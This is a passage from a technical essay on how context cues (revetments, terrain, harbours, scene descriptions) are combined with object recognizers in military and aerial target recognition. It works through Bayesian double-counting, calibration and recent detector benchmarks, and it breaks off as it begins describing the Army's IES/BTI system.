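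Levitt did guard against one kind of repeated counting. Suppose four tanks stand between two suspected companies and could belong to either. The time needed to compare every consistent combination of units can grow exponentially with the number of units. His shortcut puts the conflicting hypotheses in a sequence and counts each piece of shared evidence toward only one of them. The product of the resulting probabilities, *k*, estimates how likely the hypotheses are to all be true, and (1 − *k*) ÷ *k* measures the conflict between them. At *k* = 0.9 the conflict is 0.11, and the software could reasonably skip the disputed companies and infer the battalion directly from the vehicles. At *k* = 0.5 the conflict is 1, and someone has to determine which company the tanks belong to.

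The paper describes a partial design, reports no trial of it, and leaves for later finding out how often forces occur on each kind of terrain. The Army's later IES/BTI system, described in *Bayesian inference based fusion of radar imagery military forces*, also matched groups of vehicles against unit models and kept its hypotheses in a network of linked probabilities.

### Changing the prior from place to place

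A more modest use of context is to leave units alone and adjust how readily the software reports a vehicle at each spot. An ordinary radar detector decides for each pixel whether its brightness is more likely to come from a target or from clutter. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, it should report a target when

P(brightness | target) ÷ P(brightness | clutter) > P(clutter) ÷ P(target)

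The right-hand side is the prior odds against a target. If one location in 10,000 holds a vehicle, the pixel's likelihood ratio has to exceed 9,999. If a nearby hedge makes a vehicle six times as likely, a ratio of about 1,667 is enough, so the detector will report a target from a dimmer echo there than it would in the middle of a field.

Blacknell applied this principle to hedges, woodland edges and nearby vehicles. Using all the context improved the detector's performance on simulated radar images by about 13 percent, a modest but worthwhile gain.

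Two Chinese teams later tried much the same thing on real radar images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2009) adjusted the probability of a vehicle using the terrain type, the distance to a boundary such as a hedge, and the closeness of other targets. Gao, Ru and colleagues (2013), in *A Novel SAR Target Detection Algorithm Based on Contextual Knowledge*, used the same three factors after dividing the image into terrain types with a method that takes neighbouring pixels into account. Both teams found more targets with fewer false alarms than the standard detector, which compares each pixel only with the ground immediately around it. The idea therefore works outside simulation, but how well it works elsewhere depends on who chose where those vehicles stood, for the same reasons that made the grass in MSTAR a misleading cue.

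Neighbouring vehicles are harder to use as a cue than hedges, because the software is uncertain whether the neighbour is a vehicle. Suppose two bright rocks lie close together, and the software gives each a 20 percent chance of being a vehicle when judged on its own. If a nearby vehicle multiplies the odds by 6, and the software treats each rock as a confirmed vehicle when it scores the other, both rise from 1:4 to 6:4, or 60 percent, without any new evidence about either rock. How much a neighbour raises the odds should depend on how likely it is to be a vehicle itself.

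George (2018), in *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, handles this by considering all the objects in an image together, each with its own level of confidence. The method learns which objects tend to appear together in each kind of setting and uses those patterns as the starting point for a model that fuses them with the recognizer's decisions. If the kind of setting is uncertain, the model can assign probabilities to several. George reports that context can dramatically improve low-confidence classifications, which is where one would expect the gain, since context can add little to a classification that is already confident.

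A prior also goes out of date. Copsey and colleagues (2004) treated terrain and neighbouring objects as evidence about a target, and let the prior age between the first sighting and the arrival of the weapon. Suppose a surveillance aircraft finds the launcher in the revetment at noon, with a probability of 85.8 percent, and a missile will arrive two hours later. If launchers stay in one place for four hours on average, and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that this one is still there is

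e^(−2/4) = 61 percent

and the probability that the missile will find a launcher in that revetment is 0.858 × 0.61, or about 52 percent. The missile's own recognizer should start from 52 percent. Starting from 85.8 would assume that nothing moves in two hours, and starting from 1 percent would throw away everything the aircraft learned.

### A recent test with groceries and litter

The same kind of calculation can be applied to the output of a modern neural network. A simple example is the Scene Context Update algorithm, which King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*. One network labels the scene, such as "refrigerator" or "counter". Another draws boxes around objects and gives each box a score for every class. The algorithm multiplies each score by P(object | scene), calculated from counts in the training images, and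 picks the class with the highest product.

King and colleagues tested it on photographs of partly hidden objects: ten grocery items around one home, and litter outdoors. Overall precision and recall were equal in all four comparisons, so a single figure represents both.

| Test objects | Detector's training images | Detector alone | With scene counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Partly hidden groceries | 70.3% | 71.0% |
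| Groceries | Unobstructed groceries | 51.1% | 57.4% |
| Groceries | Both kinds | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Litter | Litter | 29.7% | 28.6% |

Only the 6.3-point gain is substantial. It came in the test where the detector had never seen a partly hidden item in training and so had the most trouble with appearance. The changes in the first and last rows could each be a single object, in test sets of roughly 140 and 90. The grocery test also favors the method, because the counts and the test photographs came from the same home, and another household might keep the same items in different places.

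There is a flaw in the rule as well. A detector's score usually already reflects how common each class was in training. P(object | scene) reflects it again. For combining two models that each give a probability, *Beyond Discrimination* (2026), which deals with recognizing animals from sound recordings and location, derives the correct rule. In odds form, with independent evidence, it comes to:

combined odds = odds from appearance × odds from context ÷ prior odds

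With the launcher's numbers, this is (20 ÷ 99) × (30 ÷ 99) ÷ (1 ÷ 99), which gives odds of 600:99, or 85.8 percent, as before. Without the final division, the answer is 5.8 percent, because the calculation counts the rarity of launchers twice. That is lower than either piece of evidence gives alone, even though both favour a launcher.

The litter results seem to fit this pattern. Cups make up 5.4 percent of the litter on pavement, 5.6 percent in vegetation and 5.7 percent on sand, so the scene provides almost no evidence about whether an object is a cup. Plastic bags make up between 25 and 32 percent, so the rule favors them over cups by about 5 to 1 in every scene. With the rule, recall for plastic bags rose from 51.9 to 55.6 percent, and recall for cups fell from 25 percent to zero. There were too few cups to prove that the rule's bias caused the drop, but dividing by P(object) would have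 removed that bias with little extra work.

The table of counts also contains zeros. For example, no training image showed a carton of soy milk on a counter, so the algorithm multiplies that possibility by zero and can never report one there, however clear the picture. Most of the remaining errors are between objects found in the same scene, which context does little to separate, just as a revetment does little to distinguish a launcher from other military vehicles.

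King and colleagues' other method trained a separate detector for each kind of scene and did much better, scoring 85.5 percent on groceries and 37.9 percent on litter. The per-item figures suggest that it was tested on a somewhat different set of objects, so the margin is uncertain.

### Counting the same revetment twice

Go back to the launcher and suppose that the image network was trained on whole chips. It has learned about revetments by itself, and when it sees a matching vehicle behind an earth wall it reports 85.8 percent, which is right. An engineer who doesn't know this then adds a map layer of known revetments, with its ratio of 30:

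posterior odds = 600:99 × 30 = 18,000:99  
stated probability of a launcher = 99.5 percent

About 8 of the 56 flagged vehicles in revetments are still trucks. Someone relying on the system's figure of 99.5 percent would expect about 0.3, so the system understates the risk of hitting a truck by a factor of roughly 26. The higher figure may well lead to a decision to strike that would not have been made at 85.8 percent.

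Double counting can also make the estimate too low. A matching vehicle in the open has a 7.6 percent chance of being a launcher. If the system counts the missing revetment twice, its estimate falls to 3.3 percent, and the 32 launchers outside revetments become even easier to overlook.

A cue can also be counted twice without a map. If the surveillance aircraft used the revetment to reach its 85.8 percent and passed that figure on, the missile's recognizer must not multiply the odds by 30 again when it sees the same vehicle behind the same wall. Similarly, an analyst who reads "launcher, 86 percent" on the screen should not become more confident after noticing the revetment, because the figure already includes it. The analyst's mistake is the hardest to prevent because the software doesn't record it.

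Dependence can also creep in when the network never uses the wall as a cue, because of the echoes that an earth wall can add. Suppose 20 percent of the trucks in revetments match a launcher, and 3.7 percent of the others do. The average over all trucks is still 4 percent, because so few of them stand in revetments, and an ordinary test would find nothing wrong. But inside a revetment the appearance ratio is now 80 ÷ 20 = 4 instead of 20:

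posterior odds = 1:99 × 30 × 4 = 120:99  
probability of a launcher = 54.8 percent

A system that assumed independence would state 85.8 percent.

### Ways to prevent it

The designer can check whether the two kinds of evidence overlap by comparing the scores of known vehicles inside and outside revetments, one class at a time. If trucks score higher as launchers inside revetments, multiplying the ratios will give the wrong answer.

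Masking is the most direct remedy. If the network is given only the vehicle's pixels, in both training and use, it can't learn the revetment, which is then counted only once, through the map layer. The mask has to be fairly exact, because a loose box around a launcher includes a lot of earth wall. Masking also can't remove echoes that the wall adds to the vehicle's pixels, so it wouldn't fix the 54.8 percent problem.

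To solve that problem, the designer can model the dependence by measuring how often each class matches inside and outside revetments, then using whichever pair of rates applies. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Krieg, 2001) describes the general tool, with target recognition as the example. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows show which variables influence which. For example, a target's class might influence both its radio emissions and its speed. To represent the effect of the wall, the designer would draw an arrow from "revetment" to "appearance score", in addition to the arrows from "launcher" to each. Every added arrow requires more numbers, though. With one cue, the appearance score needs four match rates instead of two, and with five yes-or-no cues it would need 64.

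A model can also learn the overlap from data. *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2019) deals with telling very similar categories apart in photographs when the location is known. It warns that an image classifier may already have picked up the location from the background, in which case a location prior will "double-count" it. The remedy is to freeze the image classifier and train a second network to supply only what the classifier leaves unexplained. The two are added as log-odds, which is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. In the launcher example, with natural logarithms:

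−4.60 (prior) + 3.00 (appearance) + 3.40 (revetment) = 1.80, or 85.8 percent

If the image network has already used the revetment, its output for this vehicle is 1.80, and the second network should learn to add about zero. If the image network has used half the information, the second network adds the other half. This is probably the best choice when there are enough labelled images. The designer should keep those images separate from the ones used to train the image network, because networks are often overconfident on images they were trained on.

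The last step is to calibrate the combined output. A system is calibrated if, among the vehicles to which it gives a 90 percent probability of being launchers, about 90 percent are launchers. The designer tests the finished system on vehicles of known class. If only 86 percent of the vehicles given a probability of 99.5 percent are launchers, the designer changes that output to 86 percent. This corrects for overlaps that nobody thought of, but checking high probabilities takes a lot of data because a correct 99.5 percent would mean only one mistake in 200 vehicles.

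Calibration also can't correct the order in which the system ranks vehicles. Suppose a poor match in a revetment has an appearance ratio of 2, and an excellent match in the open has a ratio of 200. Combining these correctly with context gives 2 × 30 = 60 and 200 × 0.41 = 82, so an analyst should look at the vehicle in the open first. Counting the context twice gives 1,800 and 33, which puts the vehicle in the revetment first. Calibration normally changes the stated probabilities but keeps their order, so that vehicle would stay at the top of the list.

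When the overlap between sources can't be measured, cruder rules are available. *Practical Context Awareness* (2012), a study of predicting what people will do on their phones, considered averaging the probabilities from different sources of context or using only the most confident source. For the launcher, the average of 16.8 and 23.3 percent is about 20 percent. An average can't exceed its highest input, so repeated evidence can't push it to 99.5 percent, but this also prevents two good, independent pieces of evidence from reinforcing each other. Using the most confident source is risky because its confidence may come only from noise or a shortage of examples.

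### Where the numbers come from

The most obvious source for the 60 and 2 percent in the example is counts. Analysts go through past images of vehicles whose class they have confirmed and record how many stood in revetments. Krieg contrasts such "classical" probabilities, which need a substantial amount of data, with "Bayesian" ones, which express how strongly a person believes something and belong to the person more than to the event. Belief is thus a second source. A third is doctrine, the written rules for how an army deploys, which Levitt used for the models of units and formations.

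Counts of launchers will usually be small, so the likelihood ratio is much less certain than it looks. Suppose analysts have confirmed 10 launchers, 6 of them in revetments, and 100 trucks, 2 of them in revetments. The ratio is 30, as in the example. If every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between 31 and 83 percent for launchers, and between 0.6 and 7 percent for trucks. The ratio could then be anywhere from about 7 to 100, and the probability that a matching vehicle in a revetment is a launcher could be anywhere from about 59 to 95 percent, a range that a display showing only "85.8 percent" leaves out.

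Most of the uncertainty comes from the trucks, because only two of them were in revetments. With 20 out of 1,000 trucks in revetments, and still only 10 launchers, the ratio would lie between about 13 and 50 and the probability between about 72 and 91 percent. The designer can therefore reduce the uncertainty by counting more trucks, which are far easier to find than launchers. The probability also depends on the prior, and drops from 85.8 to 75 percent if launchers are one vehicle in 200 instead of one in 100.

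Expert judgement and counts can go into the same calculation. *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (2025), a study of land-cover mapping, gives the standard form for class frequencies, in which the probability of a frequency φ, after seeing *N* examples of the class, is proportional to

φ^(α + *N* − 1)

The number α represents prior belief and is added to the count, so an expert's opinion can be written as a number of imaginary examples. Suppose an analyst believes that 60 percent of launchers stand in revetments, and the designer gives this opinion the same weight as 10 observed launchers. It then counts as 6 launchers inside revetments and 4 outside. If later images confirm 20 real launchers, 5 of them in revetments, the best estimate becomes (6 + 5) ÷ (10 + 20), or 37 percent. The choice of weight is also a judgement, but it is written down,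 so others can object to it.

The same method removes the zeros that ruled out soy milk on the counter. For settings with too few observations, *Practical Context Awareness* used Laplace correction, which usually adds one imaginary example of each outcome. If none of 20 known launchers stood in woodland, the estimate becomes 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5 percent, instead of zero. The software could then report a launcher in woodland if its appearance provided good evidence.

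More data doesn't always help if it measures something slightly different from what is needed. *Improving Image Classification with Location Context* (2015) built location priors for photographs from the labels of the nearest training photographs, and also from hashtags that people had used nearby. These priors made results worse for most classes and lowered overall performance. One possible reason is that a handful of nearby photographs gives a very noisy estimate. Another is that what people photograph or tag in a place may differ from what is there.

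*Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2019) addresses that second difficulty by modelling the photographers as well as the objects. It keeps the location prior separate from the image classifier, so the two can be trained on unrelated collections as long as both use the same categories. That would suit military work, where the sharpest images of a launcher may come from a parade and the best records of where it operates from reports without images. The method assumes that every category is equally common, which would be badly wrong for launchers and trucks.

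Military records have a selection bias like the one a photographer introduces, because analysts search for launchers where they expect them, and revetments are easy to find. Suppose 60 percent of launchers are in revetments, and analysts find 90 percent of those but only 45 percent of the ones in the open. Then 75 percent of the launchers in their records will be in revetments (54 out of every 72). If the software uses that figure to direct the next search, analysts will look at revetments even more, and the next records will seem to confirm the figure.

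## Letting a network learn from the surroundings

Counting how often each cue occurs takes time and covers only the cues somebody thought of. The alternative is to give a neural network the surroundings and let it learn which parts help. Many recent detectors for aerial and satellite images do this, and it usually raises their benchmark scores. It is harder to tell whether a network has learned that boats float on water or only what the harbours in its training images look like.

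Using surroundings to find vehicles is older than modern networks. *Vehicle Detection with Context* reports that some early systems used digital maps to limit the search to roads and car parks. In *Learning Spatial Context*, Heitz and Koller (2008) let the software find useful surroundings by itself, by grouping regions of a satellite image according to their appearance and their relationship to possible cars. The software discovered that cars tend to stand on road surfaces without anyone having to label a region "road". This significantly improved car detection, and a person could look at the groups and understand them, which is much harder with a modern network.

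A patrol boat moored at a quay where several trucks are parked is a useful example for comparing the newer methods. In an image with one-metre pixels, both the boat and the trucks appear as pale bars, the boat 12 by 4 pixels and each truck about 12 by 3.

### Wider and selectable receptive fields

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. The area of the image that can affect one output is that output's receptive field. If that area ends at the edge of the boat, the output can depend only on the pale bar.

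LSKNet, which Li, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Selective Kernel Network for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, designed for aerial images, widens the field with two kernels in a row. If a kernel is *k* cells wide and samples every *d*-th cell, it extends the field like this:

new width = old width + *d* × (*k* − 1)

The first kernel is 5 cells wide and samples every cell, so its field is 5 cells. The second is 7 wide and samples every third cell, which widens the field to 5 + 3 × 6 = 23 cells. A single kernel 23 cells wide would cover the same area but need more than three times as many weights.

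Networks of this kind usually shrink the image about fourfold first, so each cell would cover 4 metres and the boat would be three cells long. The narrow field would then be 20 metres across and contain the boat, some water and the edge of the quay. The wide field would be 92 metres across and contain much of the harbour basin and the parked trucks.

The network next calculates two weights between 0 and 1 for every cell, one for the narrow field and one for the wide. It multiplies each set of features by its weight, adds the results, and uses the sum to strengthen or weaken the original features in that cell. The network can therefore draw heavily on the wide field for the boat's cells and rely on the narrow one for a football pitch, which has distinctive lines.

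Li, Hou and colleagues tested this on DOTA, a collection of 2,806 aerial images with 188,282 labelled objects in 15 classes. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more objects without adding false alarms. With fixed fields of 11, 23, 29 and 39 cells, the scores were 80.80, 80.94, 80.91 and 80.84 percent. Letting the network choose between the two fields in each cell raised the score from 80.94 to 81.31 percent.

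Widening the field did almost nothing, and making it selectable added about a third of a point. These results don't show that context is useless, because even the narrowest version had plenty of it. Three stacked blocks with 11-cell fields already reach 31 cells, or 124 metres in the example. LSKNet also beat an ordinary network, ResNet-18, by 2.04 points, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute that gain to context.

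The weights also show how much of the surroundings the network uses for each class. It used the most context for bridges, which resemble roads except for the water on both sides, and the least for football pitches. One of the two measures divides the area of the field by the area of the object, so small objects rank high partly because they are small. The other measure avoids this problem and still ranks bridges above roundabouts and roundabouts above football pitches.

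Cai, Lai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Poly Kernel Inception Network for Remote Sensing Detection* that the large kernels used to widen the field also bring in considerable background noise. On DOTA, the smaller LSKNet scored 1.8 points higher on small vehicles than the earlier detector it was built on, but 3.8 points lower on harbours. LSKNet's design is still used, for example in *UFO-DETR* (2026), a detector for tiny objects in drone images. The LSKNet project's page on Ecosyste.ms lists a successor, Strip R-CNN, at 82.75 percent on DOTA, compared with 81.85 percent for the best LSKNet.

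### Adding a description of the scene to each object

A network given a wider field must learn to recognize the surroundings on its own. Another approach is to use a second network, already trained on aerial scenes, and attach its description of the surroundings to each candidate object. *SCORE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that outlines objects and names them from a typed list of classes, including classes absent from its training data.

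The second network, RemoteCLIP, was trained on aerial images paired with text. It describes an image in squares 14 pixels wide. The whole boat would fit inside one square, so that square's description already mixes boat, water and quay. SCORE widens the boat's outline, averages RemoteCLIP's descriptions inside the wider outline, and combines the result with the candidate's own features. During training, SCORE learns how far to widen the outline.

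In a further step, SCORE uses a summary of the whole image to adjust the numbers that represent each class name, so the numbers for "ship" can differ between a harbour scene and a farmland scene. For the boat, both steps should favour "ship" over "vehicle". In one example image, a version without these steps labelled many ships as vehicles, while SCORE labelled them all correctly.

Huang and colleagues trained the system on one collection of images and tested it on four others, then repeated this with a different training collection. The table gives the average mAP in percent.

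| Context added | Trained on iSAID | Trained on SIOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.25 | 28.36 |
| Surroundings of each object | 36.91 | 31.15 |
| Summary of the whole image | 36.67 | 31.43 |
| Both | 38.68 | 32.59 |

The gains of 5.4 and 4.2 points are much larger than LSKNet's, but they aren't purely due to context. When Huang and colleagues replaced RemoteCLIP with a general model trained on ordinary pictures, the average for iSAID training was only about 35.6. More than half of the 5.4 points therefore depended on using a second network trained on overhead images. The widened outline also includes the object, so RemoteCLIP may have helped partly by representing the boat itself better.

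The network's performance depends heavily on how it combines the two sources. Joining the whole-image summary to the class names without a learned step in between cut the average to about 21 percent, far below the result with the summary left out.

The gain was smallest on FAST, whose 37 classes include several models of Boeing and Airbus. A runway, like a revetment, helps little with such fine distinctions. The score rose from 11.56 to 13.67 percent, a respectable relative improvement, but the system still could not tell most of these classes apart.

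The added information can be as simple as the scale of the image. *LEVIRDet* (2026) estimates how many metres a pixel covers and adds this to the features of each candidate. A bar 12 pixels long could be a patrol boat at one metre per pixel or a dinghy at 30 centimetres per pixel. In a test on part of the data, average precision for small objects rose by 1.71 points and the overall score rose from 50.53 to 50.86 percent, then to 51.14 after a refinement. Scale should carry over well to new places, since metres are the same everywhere, but this network estimates it from the image's content and could misjudge it in an unfamiliar landscape. Where the sensor records the resolution, supplying that value would be safer.

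### Relations between detected objects

Nearby objects, such as three other boats lying bow to stern along the same quay or a row of trucks a few metres inland, are also evidence about the boat.

In a typical design, the network first finds all the candidates. For each pair, it calculates a weight from their features and often their positions and sizes. It then adds the neighbours' features to each candidate's own, in proportion to those weights. The patrol boat might receive a large contribution from the boat ahead of it and a small one from the nearest truck.

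Recent evidence comes mainly from street scenes. *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines relations between neighbouring objects with a description of the whole scene. On BDD100K, a driving-image dataset, the combination worked better than either alone and reached an average precision of 32.95 percent. Adding positions and sizes helped the system locate distant objects. These results may not transfer directly to aerial images, where a vehicle can point in any direction and its apparent size varies little with distance from the camera.

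Relations can also spread errors. If the network mistakes all four boats for trucks, each one makes the others look more like trucks, much as an explicit model can count each of two bright rocks as evidence that the other is a vehicle. An engineer can find and correct the faulty multiplication in an explicit model, but here the error lies in weights that the network recalculates for every image.

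### Land-sea masks for ships

A simpler rule for a ship detector is to ignore the land. *SMPISD-MTPNet* (2024) describes the classic procedure, in which software separates land from sea, looks for candidates in the water, then checks each one. This removes false alarms from buildings and cranes, but if the boundary is wrong by a few metres, it can also remove a patrol boat near the shore.

Excluding objects near the shore can remove many of the targets. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used satellite radar to map vessels in coastal waters around the world. They left objects within a kilometre of the shore unclassified because of ambiguous coastlines and rocks. That is reasonable for a map of industrial fishing, even though most fishing vessels keep fairly close to shore, but it would exclude nearly everything of interest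 to somebody watching a naval harbour.

Ke, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scene-aware SAR ship detection guided by unsupervised sea-land segmentation*, apply the mask inside the network instead, because a faulty mask applied to the final detections could delete real ships. Their software first sorts the images into inshore and offshore scenes. For inshore scenes, it picks the brightness threshold that best divides the pixels into two groups, and treats the bright group as land. (The text of the paper has the two labels the wrong way round, but the formula requires this reading.) On land, the network then multiplies its features by

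1 − λ

where λ is a number it learns to set for each image. By its construction λ cannot exceed 0.5, so the network never dims the land by more than half.

That limit matters for the patrol boat because metal hulls are bright in radar images, so the threshold may well group the boat with the quay. A hard mask would then remove the boat, but the soft mask leaves at least half of its signal, so the network can still detect it if that signal is strong enough.

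On SSDD, a public collection of SAR ship images, the method scored 63.5 percent mAP, compared with 62.5 for a standard detector without the mask. The score for small ships rose from 61.9 to 63.8, but in what appears to be the large-ship column it fell from 39.0 to 23.1, probably because a large ship forms a big bright area that thresholding misclassifies as land. Ke and colleagues recognized this risk, so they leave offshore scenes unmasked. Masking every scene reduced the overall score to 62.2, slightly below the standard detector's.

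### What the gains show

Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues (2009) complained that researchers mostly tested context on their own datasets with non-standard baselines, which made its contribution hard to isolate. Standard benchmarks have reduced that problem, but the DOTA, BDD100K and SSDD results all come from test images in the same collection as the training images. If the same harbour appears in both training and test images, a network can score well by memorising that boats lie along a particular quay, just as networks could exploit the grass in MSTAR.

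Testing on a different collection is a better check, which makes the SCORE results more persuasive. Some overlap remains, because iSAID and SOTA, one of the four test collections, both draw on DOTA. But the average for the other three still rises from about 32.2 to 37.4 percent, so shared places can't explain most of the gain.

Background had the opposite effect in Shaya's radar experiments, probably because staff had parked the vehicles, while the ships and aircraft in the satellite collections were where their owners had put them. Ships are on water in all of those collections, and a network that learns this can use it to recognize ships in a new place.

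A system can't memorize the places in a collection it never trains on. *DGL-RSIS* (2025) uses general models without further training and compares different ways of cutting an object out of an iSAID image. It measures how closely the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over the classes.

| What the model receives | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Object alone, everything else masked | 6.82% |
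| Upright box around the object | 19.22% |
| The same box, widened | 21.23% |
| Tilted box that fits the object closely | 18.78% |
| The same tilted box, widened | 21.55% |

The widened boxes give the best estimate of how much context contributes here, which is between 2 and 3 points. The increase from 6.82 to 19.22 is much larger but harder to interpret, because blank surroundings can themselves cause errors.

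Swapping backgrounds tests how much a trained detector depends on the surroundings. The ContextShift benchmark does this on a large scale. In a smaller experiment, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) took 44 images in which a detector had found a seal and placed each seal in 15 new settings. The detector missed only 42 of the 660 seals, or 6.4 percent. Based on the reported rates, 29 of those misses were on beaches, rocks and winter scenes, and virtually none were in offices or cities. If the detector had relied on context, seals should have been harder to find in an office than on a beach. More likely, sand, rock and snow hid the animal's outline. Some backgrounds also caused false detections, so the surroundings still affected the detector even though it didn't need them to find a seal.

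### Scoring the object and the full image separately

Instead of guessing how much of a score came from the background, a designer can calculate two scores. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) run a classifier once on a crop around the object and once on the full image.

A general detector first draws boxes around anything that looks like an object and gives each box an "objectness" score, *w*. The classifier names the contents of each box with a confidence *p*. The system keeps the box with the highest *w* × *p*, and uses its label if

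*w*(chosen box) × *p*(chosen box) > *w*(top box) × *p*(full image)

where the top box is the one with the highest objectness. Otherwise it uses the label from the full image. When the chosen box is also the top box, the rule simply picks the more confident answer.

Suppose the crop of the patrol boat gives "truck" with 45 percent confidence and the full image gives "boat" with 80 percent. The system answers "boat". For a truck on the deck of a ferry, the crop might give "truck" with 90 percent confidence and the full image "boat" with 80 percent, so the system answers "truck". Under the same rule, the water determines the answer in the first case but not in the second.

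Janouskova and colleagues tested this on ordinary photographs. The table below shows the percentage accuracies of ConvNeXt networks. They trained the networks in the last row on the benchmark's own images, using crops of those images for the object column. The other rows use a ready-made network.

| Test photographs | Full image | Object crop | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mostly typical backgrounds | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
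| Hard ImageNet, object closely tied to background | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because they fool classifiers | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |
| Spawrious, dog breeds with their backgrounds changed | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

Fusion did at least as well as either source on the first four rows, which cover typical and moderately unusual backgrounds. On the last two rows it did much better than the full image but worse than the crop. On Spawrious, where the background was misleading, it scored 11 points lower than the crop. A network can be very confident when the background is familiar, and the fusion rule has no way to detect when that confidence is misplaced.

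Cropping to the animal may improve accuracy on rare backgrounds partly because it makes the animal larger in the network's input, as well as removing background. Cropping each photograph to its centre, without locating the animal, gave 76.7 percent accuracy on rare backgrounds, compared with 71.6 percent for full photographs and 77.6 percent for crops around the animal. A central crop also removes some background, so this result can't separate the two effects. Even with crops around the animal, accuracy was 11.5 points lower on rare backgrounds than on common ones, so the animals in the rare-background photographs are probably harder to recognize for other reasons too.

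The weakest step is finding the object. On Hard ImageNet, the accuracy of SigLIP2, a large vision-language model, fell from 74.4 percent on full images to 57.3 percent on crops. Fusion recovered most of the loss but left accuracy 1.3 points below the full-image result. When Janouskova and colleagues used the correct label to help locate the object, fusion with the smaller network was more accurate than using the full image alone. A recognizer in the field doesn't have the correct label, and a boat of 12 by 4 pixels is much harder to locate than a dog in a photograph.

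The method also needs some adapting for aerial images. The label for a full satellite image might be "harbour", which doesn't show whether a particular bar in the image is a boat or a truck. A designer would have to replace the full image with a chip a few hundred metres across, centred on the object.

### Why an object branch still contains context

If the boat lies at 45 degrees, an upright box around it measures about 11.3 metres on each side. The boat covers 48 of the box's 128 square metres, or 37.5 percent, and the rest is water and quay. LSKNet and similar detectors draw tilted boxes, which exclude most of the water and quay.

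Even a perfect outline won't exclude the surroundings if the software applies it too late. A common method is to run the network on the full image and then keep only the features inside the outline. By then, each feature already contains information from its whole receptive field, so the features inside the boat's outline also describe the harbour.

Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, measured how much ten modern networks depend on an object's surroundings. They took everyday photographs in which people had outlined every object, and searched about 845,000 objects for the one with the most similar features. A match counted as correct if it was the same kind of object. They then turned everything outside the object grey and searched again, using features from the same area as before.

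With the surroundings removed, the networks kept between 28 and 67 percent of their original accuracy. On average, they kept 20 percent for the smallest third of the objects and 80 percent for the largest third. In one error, a toaster was matched to a remote control. A network without the global attention used in recent designs kept 66 percent, so the problem is not specific to that mechanism.

The grey background itself caused part of the loss. The network treated it as a new context, so when a search failed, the features had moved closer to those of objects photographed against plain backgrounds. The other objects in the database kept their natural backgrounds, which also put the grey version at a disadvantage. The test measures the effect of masking images for a network trained only on whole ones, and is weaker evidence about a network trained on masked images from the start.

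Dividing the features into "slots", each meant to hold one object, does not solve the problem either. A slot-based system kept 42.5 percent of its accuracy when the surroundings were removed, compared with 33.0 percent for the ordinary method with the same network. It kept more mostly because it was less accurate on full images to begin with. Meivar and Avidan got better results by adding a small module trained to keep an object's features stable as its surroundings disappear. The module reduced the dependence on context and improved searches for specific objects in full images by 3.6 to 11.9 points on one benchmark.

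A target recognizer therefore has to mask or crop each image before passing it to the network, in training as well as in use, and small targets need the most care.

### Learned or explicit context

The main practical differences are in what a designer can see and change after training.

| | Learned inside one network | Separate object and full-image scores | Explicit cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of cues | Any that reduce training errors | The same, in the full-image score | Only those somebody listed |
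| Inspection | Shows roughly where the network looked | Shows which score decided the label | Shows the weight of each cue |
| Switching one cue off | Usually means retraining | Removes all the background at once | Set its likelihood ratio to 1 |
| Data needed | Thousands of labelled images or more | The same, plus a reliable way to locate objects | Counts of the cue for each class |

The best direct comparison of accuracy comes from mushroom identification. Janouskova and colleagues identified species from photographs, then added the recorded habitat as separate evidence. The full image alone gave 43.5 percent accuracy and the crop alone 44.0, so the visible background did not help in that test. With the recorded habitat, the crop reached 48.2 percent and the full image 47.3. The habitat record therefore added about 4 points that the network had not extracted from the picture. But someone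 had to record the habitat on site, and a map of enemy revetments will be less complete than a mushroom collector's notes.

Learned context works better than context specified by an analyst when the useful cues are too many or too subtle to list, such as the arrangements of water, quay and wake that suggest a boat. The more numerous and subtle the cues, the more examples a network needs, and examples are plentiful for boats and trucks but not for missile launchers. A network trained on a few dozen confirmed launchers is likely to memorize the particular sites where they stood, while an analyst can at least estimate how often launchers use revetments and state how uncertain the estimate is.

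Inspecting a network gives limited information about how it uses learned context. LSKNet's weights can show that the network used a field 92 metres wide around the patrol boat, but not whether it responded to the water, the other boats or a crane that happened to stand in every training image of that port. Switching context off is also imprecise. SCORE has a setting that controls how strongly the surroundings count, but reducing it to zero would remove the road and the car park along with the water, and the rest of the network was trained with that input.

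A designer can combine the two approaches, for example by letting a network learn general surroundings such as water and roads, where examples are abundant, and keeping military cues such as revetments in a separate layer with stated probabilities. If the network also learns the revetments, the system will count that evidence twice.

When the crop and the full image are scored separately, both answers are also worth storing. The fused label for the patrol boat is "boat" whether the two agreed or the crop alone gave "truck". In the second case the label depends entirely on the harbour, and an analyst who sees only "boat" cannot tell.

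## Checking that a cue still holds in a new theater

In the early 1990s, the US Army tried out a recognizer in two very different theaters, Europe and Southwest Asia. The recognizer depended heavily on context, and in the desert some of its cues became much weaker and others stronger. An engineer on the project recorded which.

The system was IES/BTI, which, like Levitt's earlier design, inferred military units from radar images. It searched the images before an analyst saw them. Esch (1992) described the design in *Imagery Exploitation System/Balanced Technology Initiative* and three months later published a second paper, under the same title, on the lessons learned. The Army wanted software that could search 100 square nautical miles in five minutes, and it might need to start using that software in a new region, against a new army, within days.

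### How IES/BTI used context

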